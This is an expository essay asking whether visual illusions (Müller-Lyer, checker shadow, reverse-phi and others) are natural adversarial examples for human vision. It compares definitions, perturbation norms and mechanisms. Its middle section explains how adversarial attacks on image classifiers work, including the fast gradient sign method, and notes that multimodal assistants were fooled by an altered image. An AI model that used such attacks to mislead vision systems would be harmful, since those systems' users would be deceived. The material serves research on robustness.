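# Visual illusions as natural adversarial examples for human vision

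## Illusions, adversarial examples and how each is measured

A visual illusion is a systematic mismatch between what people see in an image or scene and some measurable property of it. For example, two lines may be the same length, yet nearly everyone sees one as longer. Psychologists have collected such figures since the nineteenth century and use them to study how vision works. Adversarial examples are much more recent and come from machine learning. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) gives a wrong answer. Typically, it is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that the program now assigns to an absurd category.

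People often call illusions the human equivalent of adversarial examples. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that deep networks, which are many-layered artificial neural networks that learn from examples, have "illusions" too. If this comparison is right, illusions expose a defect in human vision, as adversarial examples expose one in a classifier. But illusions may instead be what a well-adapted visual system should produce given an unusual picture.

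### Seven figures

Most of the research uses a small stock of pictures.

- The Müller-Lyer figure, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer devised in 1889, has two lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. On one line the fins fold back over the line like arrowheads. On the other they splay outwards, and that line looks longer.
- In the Ponzo figure, two equal horizontal bars lie one above the other across a pair of lines that converge towards the top, like railway tracks running into the distance. The upper bar looks longer.
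- The Ebbinghaus figure shows two equal discs, one in a ring of large discs and the other in a ring of small ones. The disc among the small ones looks bigger.
- Simultaneous contrast needs only two identical grey patches, one on a black background and one on a white background. The patch on black looks lighter.
- The checker shadow picture shows a chequerboard with a cylinder standing on it, which throws a shadow over some of the squares. A light square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it are exactly the same grey on the page, and they look plainly different.
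- For the Kanizsa triangle, picture three black discs, each with a wedge missing, at the corners of an imaginary triangle and with the gaps facing inwards. People see a white triangle with crisp edges lying on top of the discs, although the paper between them is blank.
- Rotating snakes is a still picture of several wheels, each made of concentric rings in which patches of dark and light colour repeat in a fixed order. The wheels seem to turn slowly, mostly the ones the viewer is not looking at directly.

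The inducer is the part of a figure that causes the illusion but is not the part people judge, such as the fins in the Müller-Lyer figure, the ring of discs in the Ebbinghaus figure, or the background in simultaneous contrast. A control image is the same figure with its inducers removed or altered so that people see no illusion, such as the Müller-Lyer lines without fins or the Kanizsa discs turned so that their gaps face outwards. Experimenters need controls because people misjudge lengths and greys a little even without inducers.

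### Scene, image and percept

To say that vision made an error, we have to specify what it was wrong about. The physical scene is the arrangement of surfaces and lights. The image is the pattern of light that the scene casts on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The percept is what the observer sees.

The image does not settle what the scene is. Blakeslee and McCourt (2015), in *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms and observer strategies*, give the relation for grey surfaces as

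$$L(x,y) = I(x,y) \cdot R(x,y),$$

where $L$ is the light that reaches the eye from a point, $I$ is the illumination falling on that point, and $R$ is the reflectance, the share of the light that the surface sends back. The eye receives only the product. A white paper that reflects 80% of the light in a dim corner (100 units, to invent a number) sends 80 units to the eye. So does a dark paper that reflects 20% under a lamp of 400 units. Without some further assumption about the lighting, no calculation on the number 80 can recover which paper it was. Size and motion have the same problem: a small near object and a large distant one can cast images of equal size, and, as *An Empirical Explanation of the Speed-Distance Effect* points out, objects at many different distances and speeds produce the same speed on the retina. Vision scientists call this the inverse problem.

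Whether an illusion counts as a mistake depends partly on whether an author compares the percept with the image or with the scene it depicts, and authors do not always say which. In the checker shadow illusion, two squares look different even though they send equal light to the eye. The percept doesn't match the image, but it does match the depicted scene, in which one square has light paint and the other dark paint. The Müller-Lyer lines depict nothing in particular, so the only obvious standard is their measured length on the page.

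Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, rejects the inverse problem as a starting point. He argues that if the light reaching the eye were so ambiguous, vision could never have started, because an animal would need knowledge of the world before it could see. He follows James Gibson, who held that animals in their normal surroundings receive patterns that specify the properties they need to perceive. For example, Warren describes an African fish that senses objects by the electric "shadow" they cast on its skin. For most objects, whatever their size, shape or material, the steepness of the shadow's edge divided by its peak gives the distance. But a metal sphere at 3 cm produces the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 cm, and fish trained to swim to the nearer object misjudged the sphere's distance by the predicted 1.5 cm. Perfect metal spheres are rare where the fish lives. Both views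 therefore predict illusions, but they disagree about whether the light in an animal's normal surroundings is ambiguous.

### Measuring an illusion by matching

The standard way to measure an illusion is to cancel it by adjusting one of two stimuli until they look equal. The illusion's magnitude is the physical difference needed to make them look equal, usually given as a percentage. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer sees a 100 mm line with outward fins and uses a mouse to adjust the length of a plain line beside it until the two look equal. If the plain line then measures 112 mm, the magnitude is 12%. If the same observer sets the plain line to 101 mm when the fins are removed, the fins account for only about 11 of those 12 percentage points.

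Psychologists call this procedure the method of adjustment, and they call the setting at which the two things look alike the point of subjective equality. Careful versions start the adjustable part at a random size and run the match in both directions, since people may treat the thing they are adjusting differently from the thing they are copying. *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* tested thirteen illusions this way, with two trials in each direction, for 52 trials per person. With so few trials per illusion, a single observer's score must be fairly noisy.

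Other methods don't use a mouse. In a forced-choice task, the observer sees two figures and says which disc is larger. The experimenter can present a fixed set of sizes many times in random order, plot how often people answer "larger" at each size, and find the size at which the answers split evenly. The steepness of that curve shows how finely the observer can tell sizes apart, which is separate from how far the illusion shifts their judgments. A staircase procedure saves time by adjusting the size from trial to trial based on the observer's answers.

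These methods don't always agree, though they should. *Quantifying the Ebbinghaus figure effect* refers to contradictory results from different ways of measuring that one figure. Differences in viewing conditions and displays may explain some of the disagreement. In the thirteen-illusion study, people could look anywhere for as long as they liked. *Human Occipital and Parietal GABA Selectively Influence Visual Perception* describes an Ebbinghaus display shown for half a second, to the side of where people were looking. That display also paired a disc surrounded by small discs with one surrounded by large discs. If the two rings change the disc's apparent size in opposite directions, this comparison adds the two effects and should give a larger magnitude than a match against a plain disc.

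The crudest way to measure an illusion is to ask people what they see. In *Evaluation of a brief online multi-index assessment for predicting increased psychotic-like experiences*, participants looked at the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and Ponzo figures and indicated whether the two parts of each were the same size, scoring 1 if they reported a difference and 0 if not. This score cannot distinguish a 3% illusion from a 20% one, and a person who remembers the picture from a schoolbook may answer "the same" while still seeing a difference. *Intact Susceptibility to Visual Illusions in Autistic Individuals* suggests that such verbal reports may be one reason why studies of autism have disagreed. *Susceptibility to Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer illusions in autistic children* (Manning, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) compared three methods on the same two figures.

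The wording of the question matters most for illusions of grey. An experimenter can ask about brightness (how much light seems to come from a patch) or lightness (how pale or dark the surface seems). Blakeslee and McCourt asked observers to match patches for both qualities. The matches were the same when the lighting in the picture looked uniform, but clearly different when a patch seemed to lie in shadow or under a transparent film.

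Blakeslee and McCourt used this to reinterpret experiments by Alan Gilchrist. He had put a black paper target in strong light and a white one in shadow, with a thirtyfold difference in illumination, so that both sent equal light to the eye. When a mask hid the lighting, observers matched both targets to a middle grey. When they could see the lighting, they matched one to black and the other to white. Blakeslee and McCourt think the observers had switched questions, matching brightness in the first case and judging the shade of the paper itself in the second. Gilchrist (2015), in *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms*, a commentary with the same title as the paper it answers, rejects this because his instructions asked for lightness and he sees no reason to think people did anything else. Yet he also reports that lightness and brightness matches were qualitatively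 different in another of his experiments. The two sides disagree about what the observers were doing, but they agree that the two kinds of match can differ, so a published magnitude for simultaneous contrast or the checker shadow is hard to interpret without the instruction given to observers.

### How a classifier works and how an attacker changes its answer

A deep network receives an image as a list of numbers. A common format is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per category, and ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the category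 with the highest probability is the label.

The weights come from training. The network processes a labelled photograph, and the training program computes the loss, a number that is large when the network gave the correct category a low probability. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves to the next photograph.

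An attacker runs the same machinery on the picture. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient now gives, for each pixel value, how the loss would change if that value moved. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

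Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $J$ the loss and $\nabla_x J$ its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each pixel value changes by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes can have a large effect because there are a great many of them and they all push the output in the same direction. Suppose the simplest possible classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 (again, invented numbers). An attacker who shifts all 150,528 values by 0.007, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. After softmax, a rise of that size in one score multiplies the odds of its category by more than 30,000. Random changes of the same size mostly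 cancel out and would typically move the total by about 0.03.

A simple linear classifier trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens made errors on 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the attacked ones. The attack used an $\epsilon$ of a quarter of the full range from white to black, which leaves the digits readable to a person. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, made the deep network GoogLeNet confidently label a panda as a gibbon, though it had labelled the original image correctly. Deep networks are only roughly linear, so attacks work better when they take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Other attacks aim for the nearest decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network is balanced between two answers. Wiyatno and colleagues report that one of these, DeepFool, fools ImageNet networks with changes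 ten times smaller than the one-step attack needs.

Adversarial examples were discovered slightly earlier. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a label of their choosing. They could make the network AlexNet label any picture "ostrich" with changes that people could hardly see. Handwritten digits under random noise so heavy that people could barely read them still got the right label about half the time, while adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images were also misclassified by other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples.

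Researchers usually measure how much an attack changes an image with Lp norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, which $\epsilon$ limits in the one-step recipe. The L2 norm, which Szegedy and colleagues minimised, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers can look for the smallest change that flips the label, but most current comparisons set a maximum change and count how many images still get the right label under attack. Robust models are networks trained on adversarial examples to resist small changes, but they can still be fooled. The four in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) label 71% to 80% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and 42% to 62% under a strong attack that may change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255. In *VanillaBench*,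 Bunzel (2026) found that robust ImageNet models were also less accurate on clean photographs than ordinary models of the same design, by 8.5 percentage points on average. Chatbots that accept pictures can be fooled too. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an altered photograph of a pizza that assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described in terms of elephants.

A large illusion magnitude means a strong illusion, but a large minimum change means a classifier that is hard to fool. Finding an adversarial example by following the gradient requires the network's weights, or at least a similar network to practise on. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that nobody has that kind of access to a brain. People instead found the classic illusions by drawing figures and noticing that they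 looked wrong.

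## Whether illusions meet the definition of an adversarial example

Researchers have published several definitions of an adversarial example, and the same illusion can meet one but not another. Whether it matters that people drew the classic illusions instead of calculating them depends on the definition.

### Three definitions

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, took the formal definition that machine-learning researchers use for networks and applied it to people. Let $f$ be whatever gives the answers, whether a network or an observer. Start from an image $i$ with the true label $l$, which $f$ gets right, so $f(i) = l$. Then add a change $\delta$ to the pixel values. The result is an adversarial example if

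$$f(i+\delta) \neq l \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \epsilon.$$

The researcher fixes the size limit $\epsilon$ beforehand, and $p$ selects the norm. Besides L2 and L-infinity, the usual choices include L0, which counts the changed pixels, and L1, which adds up the sizes of the changes. This version is untargeted, so any wrong label counts, whereas in the targeted version the change must produce a label the attacker chose in advance.

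Elsayed and colleagues use a looser definition, which Ian Goodfellow and others published in 2017. Under it, an adversarial example is any input to a machine learning model that an attacker "has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The definition doesn't limit the size of the change, so the change can be visible. Elsayed and colleagues point out that if changes had to be invisible, there could be no adversarial examples for people, because a picture that changes someone's answer has changed what that person sees. A mistake also can't be defined as a departure from human judgement, because then people could never make one.

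Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, keeps a formula but drops the size limit. With $g$ as an oracle, meaning a source of correct answers, an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq g(x).$$

Experts or accurate physical measurements can serve as the oracle that supplies the correct answer, but the average person can't. Borji thinks the limit on the size of the perturbation has made the research problem contrived. Someone who tampers with a traffic sign to mislead a self-driving car doesn't need to hide the change if nobody is watching.

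Six properties tend to come up when people compare illusions with adversarial examples, and the definitions require fewer of them than one might expect.

| Property | Formal definition | Definition by intent | Definition without a size limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The change is small | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Any starting image will do | Required, as Wichmann and Geirhos apply it | Not required | Not required |
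| The attacker can choose the wrong answer | Targeted version only | Not required | Not required |
| The true answer stays the same | Assumed | Assumed | Required |
| Someone searched for it by optimisation | Not required | Only a deliberate design | Not required |
| The change is invisible | Not required | Not required | Not required |

An illusion fits the notation if the control image is the starting image and the inducers are the change. People correctly judge the bare Müller-Lyer lines to be about equal, but they answer wrongly once the fins are added.

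### How large a change an illusion needs

Take a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white. In the middle is a patch of 40 by 40 pixels with the value 0.6, and everything around it is 0.5. Now darken the surround to 0.2. The patch looks lighter, although none of its 1,600 pixels has changed. The other 48,576 pixels have each changed by 0.3, so the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.3 and the L2 norm is

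$$0.3 \times \sqrt{48{,}576} \approx 66.$$

An attack on a classifier is typically allowed to change each pixel by at most 0.01. Changing all 50,176 pixels by that much gives an L2 norm of $0.01 \times \sqrt{50{,}176} \approx 2.2$. The illusion's largest pixel change and its L2 norm are both about thirty times these limits.

Weakening the inducer to fit the limit would mean a surround of 0.49 instead of 0.5. If an illusion of 10% at full strength shrank in proportion to the change in the surround, which is a rough assumption, it would then be about 0.3%, too small for an ordinary matching experiment to detect. A network's scores also change continuously with the pixels, but so steeply that a change of 0.01 can move the image across a decision boundary.

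For other figures, the answer depends on the norm. Four black Müller-Lyer fins on a white page, each 20 pixels long and 2 wide, change 160 pixels by the full range of 1. This gives the largest possible L-infinity norm and an L2 norm of about 12.6, but the L0 norm is only 0.3% of the image, so the fins are a small change by that measure. Borji argues more generally that Lp norms track human perception badly. Rotating a picture slightly produces a large norm, though people barely notice, while removing a few important edges can change what people see and produce only a small norm. Most illusions therefore fail the size condition as researchers usually state it, but partly because of the norms used to measure size.

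### Any picture and any wrong answer

Wichmann and Geirhos rely heavily on an argument about generality. An attacker can alter almost any photograph, whereas illusions need particular arrangements, such as the discs of the Kanizsa triangle or the viewing angle of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways. This is true of those figures, but other illusions can be made from a wider range of images. An artist can darken the surroundings of a uniform patch in almost any picture, or add fins to any line. Another illusion, reverse-phi, can be made from a moving pattern regardless of what the pattern shows. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) explains that bright regions turn dark and dark regions turn bright from one frame to the next, and people, macaques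 and flies then see the pattern move the opposite way.

This argument also has a logical gap. The formula describes one image and one change to it, so an adversarial example would still be one if the same method worked on no other image. Whether the method works on every image is a fact about the system being fooled. Generality is a good reason to worry about networks, but its absence is a weaker reason to say that a particular picture is not an adversarial example.

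Illusions fail much more clearly on whether an attacker can choose the wrong answer. Whoever draws the figure can choose the direction of the error, and to some extent its size, by choosing the inducer. For example, adding fins can make a line look longer or shorter, but can't make it look like an unrelated object.

### The true answer, the search and the onlooker

Illusions meet the requirement that the true answer stays the same more clearly than adversarial photographs do, because their true answer can be measured. In the grey image above, a light meter gives the same reading for the patch before and after the change, and a ruler can confirm that the Müller-Lyer lines keep their length. No instrument can measure whether an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Elsayed and colleagues note that the altered image probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, so its real category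 is unclear. They assume that a small change leaves the category the same, and check this against the judgments of people with unlimited time to look. That check wouldn't work in a study that tries to fool people with unlimited time, which they say would need a better source of true answers.

Illusions and adversarial examples are most alike in that both change a judgement without changing the property being judged. The checker shadow picture is an exception if the question is about the paint on the squares. Most people then answer correctly, so there is no mistake for any definition to cover.

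Adversarial examples have historically been found by optimisation, and illusions have not. Elsayed and colleagues give this as one reason why the two differ, along with the fact that illusions don't usually look like small changes to natural photographs. Borji makes a related argument that illusions take skill to create, whereas one step along the gradient is enough to fool a network on many images. His example is a drawing that shows a young woman and an old woman at once. It did take an artist careful work, but it is an ambiguous picture, which Wichmann and Geirhos treat as separate from illusions. Once someone has invented a figure like the Müller-Lyer, anyone can draw another in a few seconds. Inventing a new kind of illusion is hard, but so was fooling a network before researchers thought of using the gradient, which they could do only because they had the weights. The effort needed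 to fool a system therefore depends on access to the system as well as on its weakness.

The requirement that the change be invisible is confusing because it's easy to lose track of who isn't supposed to see it. When an attacker fools a network, the network gives the wrong answer and a human onlooker sees no difference. In an illusion, the human gives the wrong answer, so a ruler or light meter takes the onlooker's place and measures no difference in the part being judged. The observer can still see the fins or dark surround that cause the illusion.

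Many attacks on networks may not be invisible either. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people noticed most of the altered images once the limit reached 4 steps out of 255, a standard limit in comparisons of robust models, and more than 80% of them at 8 steps. *SCOOTER* (2025), a benchmark with more than 30,000 crowd-sourced ratings, covers attacks that work without any Lp limit. The inventors of these attacks had claimed that people couldn't see the changes, but people easily told the altered images from authentic ones. If visible changes disqualified an image as an adversarial example, much of the attack literature would be excluded along with the illusions.

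### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos argue that no known illusion is an adversarial example, and the argument has these steps:

1. An adversarial example for people must do what it does for networks. Given an arbitrary photograph, a small change must lead an observer to choose a category that someone picked in advance.
2. The size limit is essential. Without it the task is trivial, since an experimenter can replace a photograph of bananas with one of a crocodile.
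3. Networks fail at very small limits. ResNet-50, a common classifier, labels the same bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on the change, when no pixel value moves by more than 0.01.
4. Known illusions are particular arrangements, and none of them provides a way to do this to an arbitrary photograph.
5. So no known illusion is an adversarial example. The reverse doesn't hold: if somebody did find adversarial examples for people, those might count as a new kind of illusion.

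The argument works if we accept the targeted version and the small limit. Someone who accepts the untargeted version and measures changes with L0 can dispute step 4, at least for the Müller-Lyer fins.

Wichmann and Geirhos go beyond known illusions with their crocodile conjecture, which is that no change within the 0.01 limit will make people see the bananas as a crocodile. They argue that people recognise objects largely by shape, and a tiny change to the pixels can't move an object's outline much. They concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows. They say the conjecture would be disproved if observers looked straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, had to choose between "banana" and "crocodile", and picked the crocodile when the L-infinity limit was 0.01.

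Nobody can search properly for a counterexample, because we have no gradient for human vision, and people's answers vary from trial to trial and depend on what they saw before. The lack of a counterexample is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a network that attackers had spent years trying to break. I find the argument from shape more persuasive.

 The shape argument gives a reason why the search should fail, and experimenters can test it.

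The most serious challenge to the conjecture comes from machine-made images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) changed images so that people reported a prescribed category about 60% of the time after a 200-millisecond look. The changes had an L2 norm of at most 30. This doesn't refute the conjecture, whose limit is far tighter and allows an L2 norm of at most $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.9$ over the 150,528 values of a colour image. But the choice of limit matters a great deal, because the four black fins from the earlier example change 480 values in a colour image and have an L2 norm of about 22, which is within the limit that Gaziv and colleagues call low.

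More recent work mostly supports the view that human vision and networks fail differently. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision, but qualifies this with the narrower claim that the changes that fool networks don't fool people. Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust models draw the lines between categories where people do. They generated images on which pairs of robust models disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the images, agreed with a participant 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. A change that transfers from a robust model to people can therefore reflect a partial overlap in where they draw those lines.

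### The case for a deeper parallel

Wiyatno and colleagues think the resemblance between illusions and adversarial examples is more than superficial, for three reasons. First, both move the input away from the natural images that the system normally handles, so mechanisms that usually help cause errors. Second, both are useful as probes. For example, if an illusory effect carries over from one eye to the other, its cause must lie in the brain after the signals from the two eyes have merged. Third, some images that fool networks also affect people who see them only briefly. The first reason supports the comparison better than the second, because it offers a common cause, while errors of any kind can be informative.

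*Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, a post on an online forum, develops that claim furthest.

Its author argues that the visual cortex learns from the real world to compress what reaches the eye into a summary made of objects. The compression relies on assumptions that a suitably unusual stimulus can exploit. On this account, an illusion is the original, biological form of what machine-learning researchers call an out-of-distribution error, a failure on inputs unlike those the system learned from.

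A commenter on *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* raised three objections. Attackers can produce seemingly arbitrary errors in a network, while illusions produce a few kinds of error that are easy to interpret. Some adversarial examples are very hard to detect, while most illusions are easy to catch. Each time researchers deal with one class of adversarial examples, they find a harder one, but it seems possible to make a complete list of illusions.

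The author replied that people may have arbitrary errors too, but that each would be specific to one brain, much as an attack on a single pixel usually fools only one network. Nobody would notice these errors, because the illusions that become famous are the ones that work on most people. The author added that people can move around a picture, and that most adversarial examples stop working after small transformations. This reply answers the first objection only by assuming errors that nobody has observed, and it doesn't resolve the point about detection. A simpler problem also remains, which is that unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Networks withstand far more random noise than adversarial change, even though random noise also takes an image far from ordinary photographs.

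Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested this in one simulated fly visual system with 45,669 neurons, whose connections follow the measured wiring of the fly brain. They trained a readout to predict from the simulated activity whether an approaching object would hit or miss the fly. Then they used gradients to alter the texture of an object on a collision course until the readout classified it as a miss. Next they searched for the nearest texture that restored the correct classification. That texture was as far from the training textures as the adversarial one, so the adversarial texture's unfamiliarity did not cause the failure.

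Reverse-phi fooled the same model, and the researchers traced both failures to one quantity, the correlation between neighbouring points a moment apart:

$$g(\tau) = \langle C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t) - C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t) \rangle.$$

Here $C$ is the brightness at a point minus the average over the whole eye, $i$ is the inner of two neighbouring points, $j$ is the outer one, and the brackets mean an average over time and over all such pairs. When an object approaches, its image expands, so the brightness at $i$ appears at $j$ after the delay $\tau$. The first product is then positive on average, and a positive $g$ signals approach. If the contrast flips in between, $C_i(t-\tau)$ and $C_j(t)$ have opposite signs, and $g$ becomes negative, which signals an object moving away. The adversarial textures also made $g$ negative. Textures that the researchers optimised for this quantity alone, without access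 to the network, made the network fail.

Garcia-Duran and colleagues know of no earlier work that linked an illusion to an adversarial stimulus through a computation in one system. Their work is good evidence that the two can share a cause, but it comes from a model, and they present the textures as a hypothesis to test on real flies. Even if the cause is shared, reverse-phi is not a small change, because it inverts the contrast of the whole object.

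### What depends on the definition

Under the formal definition, with the usual limits, none of the classic illusions is an adversarial example. The definition by intent, if it extends to people, would include a figure that a psychologist drew to mislead, but not the moon's larger appearance near the horizon, which nobody designed. Borji's formula is the broadest. If the oracle is a ruler, the correct answer for the Müller-Lyer lines stays the same while the observer's answer changes, so the figure qualifies.

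Borji still rejects the parallel, for reasons outside the formula. He argues that human vision gave up a little accuracy on rare images in exchange for great robustness, just as a finger in water can't measure the temperature in degrees and doesn't need to. Adversarial examples, by contrast, are common and can lead to catastrophic mistakes. This argument is about how often errors occur and how much harm they do, so it could be right even if illusions and adversarial examples had the same mechanism. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "illusion" as the broad term and lists a network's sensitivity to individual pixels as an illusion that only AI has.

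Elsayed and colleagues asked a narrower, practical question than these definitions address, which is whether the brain resists small optimised changes to photographs. If it does, a defence is possible in principle, and engineers can look for it. If it doesn't, they may do better to build systems that stay secure even when one component is easy to fool. The classic illusions can't settle this, because their inducers are large and plainly visible. They may still help an attacker find weaknesses, as reverse-phi did in the simulated fly, where a single statistic of the input was enough to build an attack without the network's weights.

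## Kinds of illusion by mechanism

In the simulated fly, one statistic explained both the reverse-phi illusion and an adversarial texture. Other illusions resemble adversarial examples in this way only if they also work by giving a detector a misleading signal. Researchers disagree about how many illusions do, and about how to classify illusions.

### Gregory's table of causes

The British psychologist Richard Gregory thought that the brain uses signals from the eyes as evidence to guess what is in the scene. In *Knowledge in perception and illusion* (1997), he sorted illusions by kind of error and by cause. He borrowed the kinds of error from language: ambiguity, distortion, paradox and fiction (seeing something that isn't there). Two of his four causes are physical: something disturbs the light before it reaches the eye, or the nerve signals afterwards. In the other two, the brain misapplies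 knowledge, either a general rule or a fact about a particular kind of object.

| Kind of error | Light | Nerve signals | General rules | Knowledge of objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | Mist | Rivalry between the eyes | Figure and ground | Hollow face |
| Distortion | Mirage | Café wall | Müller-Lyer | Size and weight |
| Paradox | Looking-glass | Rotating spiral | Penrose triangle | Magritte mirror |
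| Fiction | Rainbow | After-images | Kanizsa triangle | Faces in the fire |

When comparing illusions with adversarial attacks, the important distinction is between illusions that come from nerve signals and those that come from general rules. The café wall illusion has rows of dark and light tiles separated by thin grey mortar lines. Alternate rows are offset, and the rows look like long wedges although they are parallel. Gregory attributes this illusion to nerve signals because it depends on brightness: it vanishes if the mortar is brighter than the light tiles or darker than the dark ones. In the hollow face illusion, the signals are correct, but the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary protruding face because faces are almost never hollow.

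Gregory rightly called the table tentative. Wenderoth (1992), in *Perceptual illusions*, had already criticized an earlier version, arguing that classifying effects before explaining them can hinder the search for explanations. The Müller-Lyer figure belongs under general rules only if Gregory's own theory of it is correct, and that theory faces serious problems.

### Changizi's single cause

Changizi, Hsieh and colleagues (2008), in *Perceiving the present and a systematization of illusions*, tried to explain more than 50 kinds of illusion with one principle. The brain takes nearly a tenth of a second to turn light into a percept, according to *Crystal (Eye) Ball* (2008), a press release from Changizi's university, RPI. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second towards something 2 metres away gets 15 cm closer, and its image grows by about 8%. Changizi and colleagues proposed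 that vision makes up for the delay by showing the scene as it will be a moment later. On their account, an illusion arises when a still picture contains features that normally accompany forward motion, because vision then corrects for motion that isn't happening.

They list seven such features, including smaller size, greater distance and closeness to a vanishing point. They also list four effects, in which part of the picture looks larger, faster, lower in contrast or nearer. Pairing each feature with each effect gives 28 predicted classes of illusion. In an example from Caltech, two squares lie on a spoked bicycle wheel. The spokes converge like the lines of a scene rushing past, so the square nearer the hub should look larger.

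Briscoe (2010), in *Perceiving the Present*, examined the better-known classes and found that several don't hold up. The scheme covers the Ebbinghaus disc that looks larger among small discs, but not the one that looks smaller among large discs. It predicts that the geometrical figures weaken when lines and background differ in colour but not in brightness, yet the most careful test he cites found nine of them just as strong without the brightness difference. He also asks why illusions aren't common in ordinary life, since almost any view contains one of the seven features. This objection seems the hardest to answer, because a brain that can sense whether its body is walking should be able to ignore the false cue. Changizi published a reply in the same journal that year.

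### Whether illusions are one category

*What Are Visual Illusions?* (Todorović, 2020) defends a narrow category of visual illusion. The classical figures contain a target, such as the shaft of the Müller-Lyer figure, and a context, such as the fins. An illusion occurs when changing the context alters how the unchanged target looks.

Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, thinks that "illusion" has no coherent definition and would divide the effects given that name into three groups. The first group contains facsimiles, such as the Ames room, a trapezoidal room that sends the eye the same light as a rectangular one when viewed through a peephole. No visual system could tell the two apart from that light, so Rogers sees no error in perceiving a rectangular room, and he says the same of the checker shadow. The second group contains effects that reflect how the visual system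 works, such as red and green light mixing to yellow. The third group, which includes most of the geometrical figures, comes from pictures too sparse to contain the information that vision normally uses. He suspects that people mostly stop calling an effect an illusion once someone explains it.

Rogers is persuasive about the facsimiles, which can't be adversarial examples under any definition that requires a mistake. His last group is less clear-cut, and he accepts a reviewer's point that sparse pictures differ from real scenes only in degree. His account also leaves open why a given sparse picture produces the same error in nearly everyone, which the mechanisms below try to explain.

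### Filters and contrast

Many cells early in the visual system respond to differences in light between neighbouring regions. A simple model of such a cell is a filter that subtracts the average light in a surrounding ring from the average light in a small centre. The grey patch from the previous section has a value of 0.6. A filter centred on the patch, with its ring on the background, gives 0.1 when the background is 0.5 and 0.4 when it is 0.2. If later stages compute brightness from such outputs, the patch looks lighter on the darker background, which is simultaneous contrast. A filter that fits entirely inside the patch gives 0 on both backgrounds, so the model needs filters of several sizes.

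White's effect shows that contrast with neighbouring areas isn't enough to explain how light a grey looks. In a pattern of vertical black and white stripes, a grey bar replaces a stretch of one black stripe, and an identical bar replaces a stretch of one white stripe. The bar on the black stripe has white along both its long sides, so contrast with its neighbours should make it look darker than the other bar, but it looks lighter.

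Blakeslee and McCourt's ODOG (oriented difference of Gaussians) model deals with this by giving the filters orientations as well as sizes. It then divides the output at each orientation by the typical strength of that orientation across the picture (contrast normalisation). Suppose, with invented numbers, that filters running along the stripes give −2 for the bar on black, because the bar is darker than the white on either side, and filters running across the stripes give +0.5, because it is lighter than the black above and below. Simple addition gives −1.5, which wrongly predicts that the bar looks darker. But the stripes excite the first set of filters all over the picture, so its typical output might be 10, against 1 for the other set. After division the sum is −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3, so the model predicts that the bar looks lighter, as it does to people.

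The Hermann grid shows that such accounts can be incomplete. It consists of black squares separated by white streets, and faint grey smudges appear at the crossings. Textbooks long explained the smudges with the simple filter: at a crossing, white streets enter the ring from four sides instead of two, so more is subtracted and the crossing looks darker. But the smudges largely disappear when the streets are drawn with a gentle wave, even though the ring still receives about the same amount of white. The cells may well do the subtraction, but it can't by itself produce the smudges.

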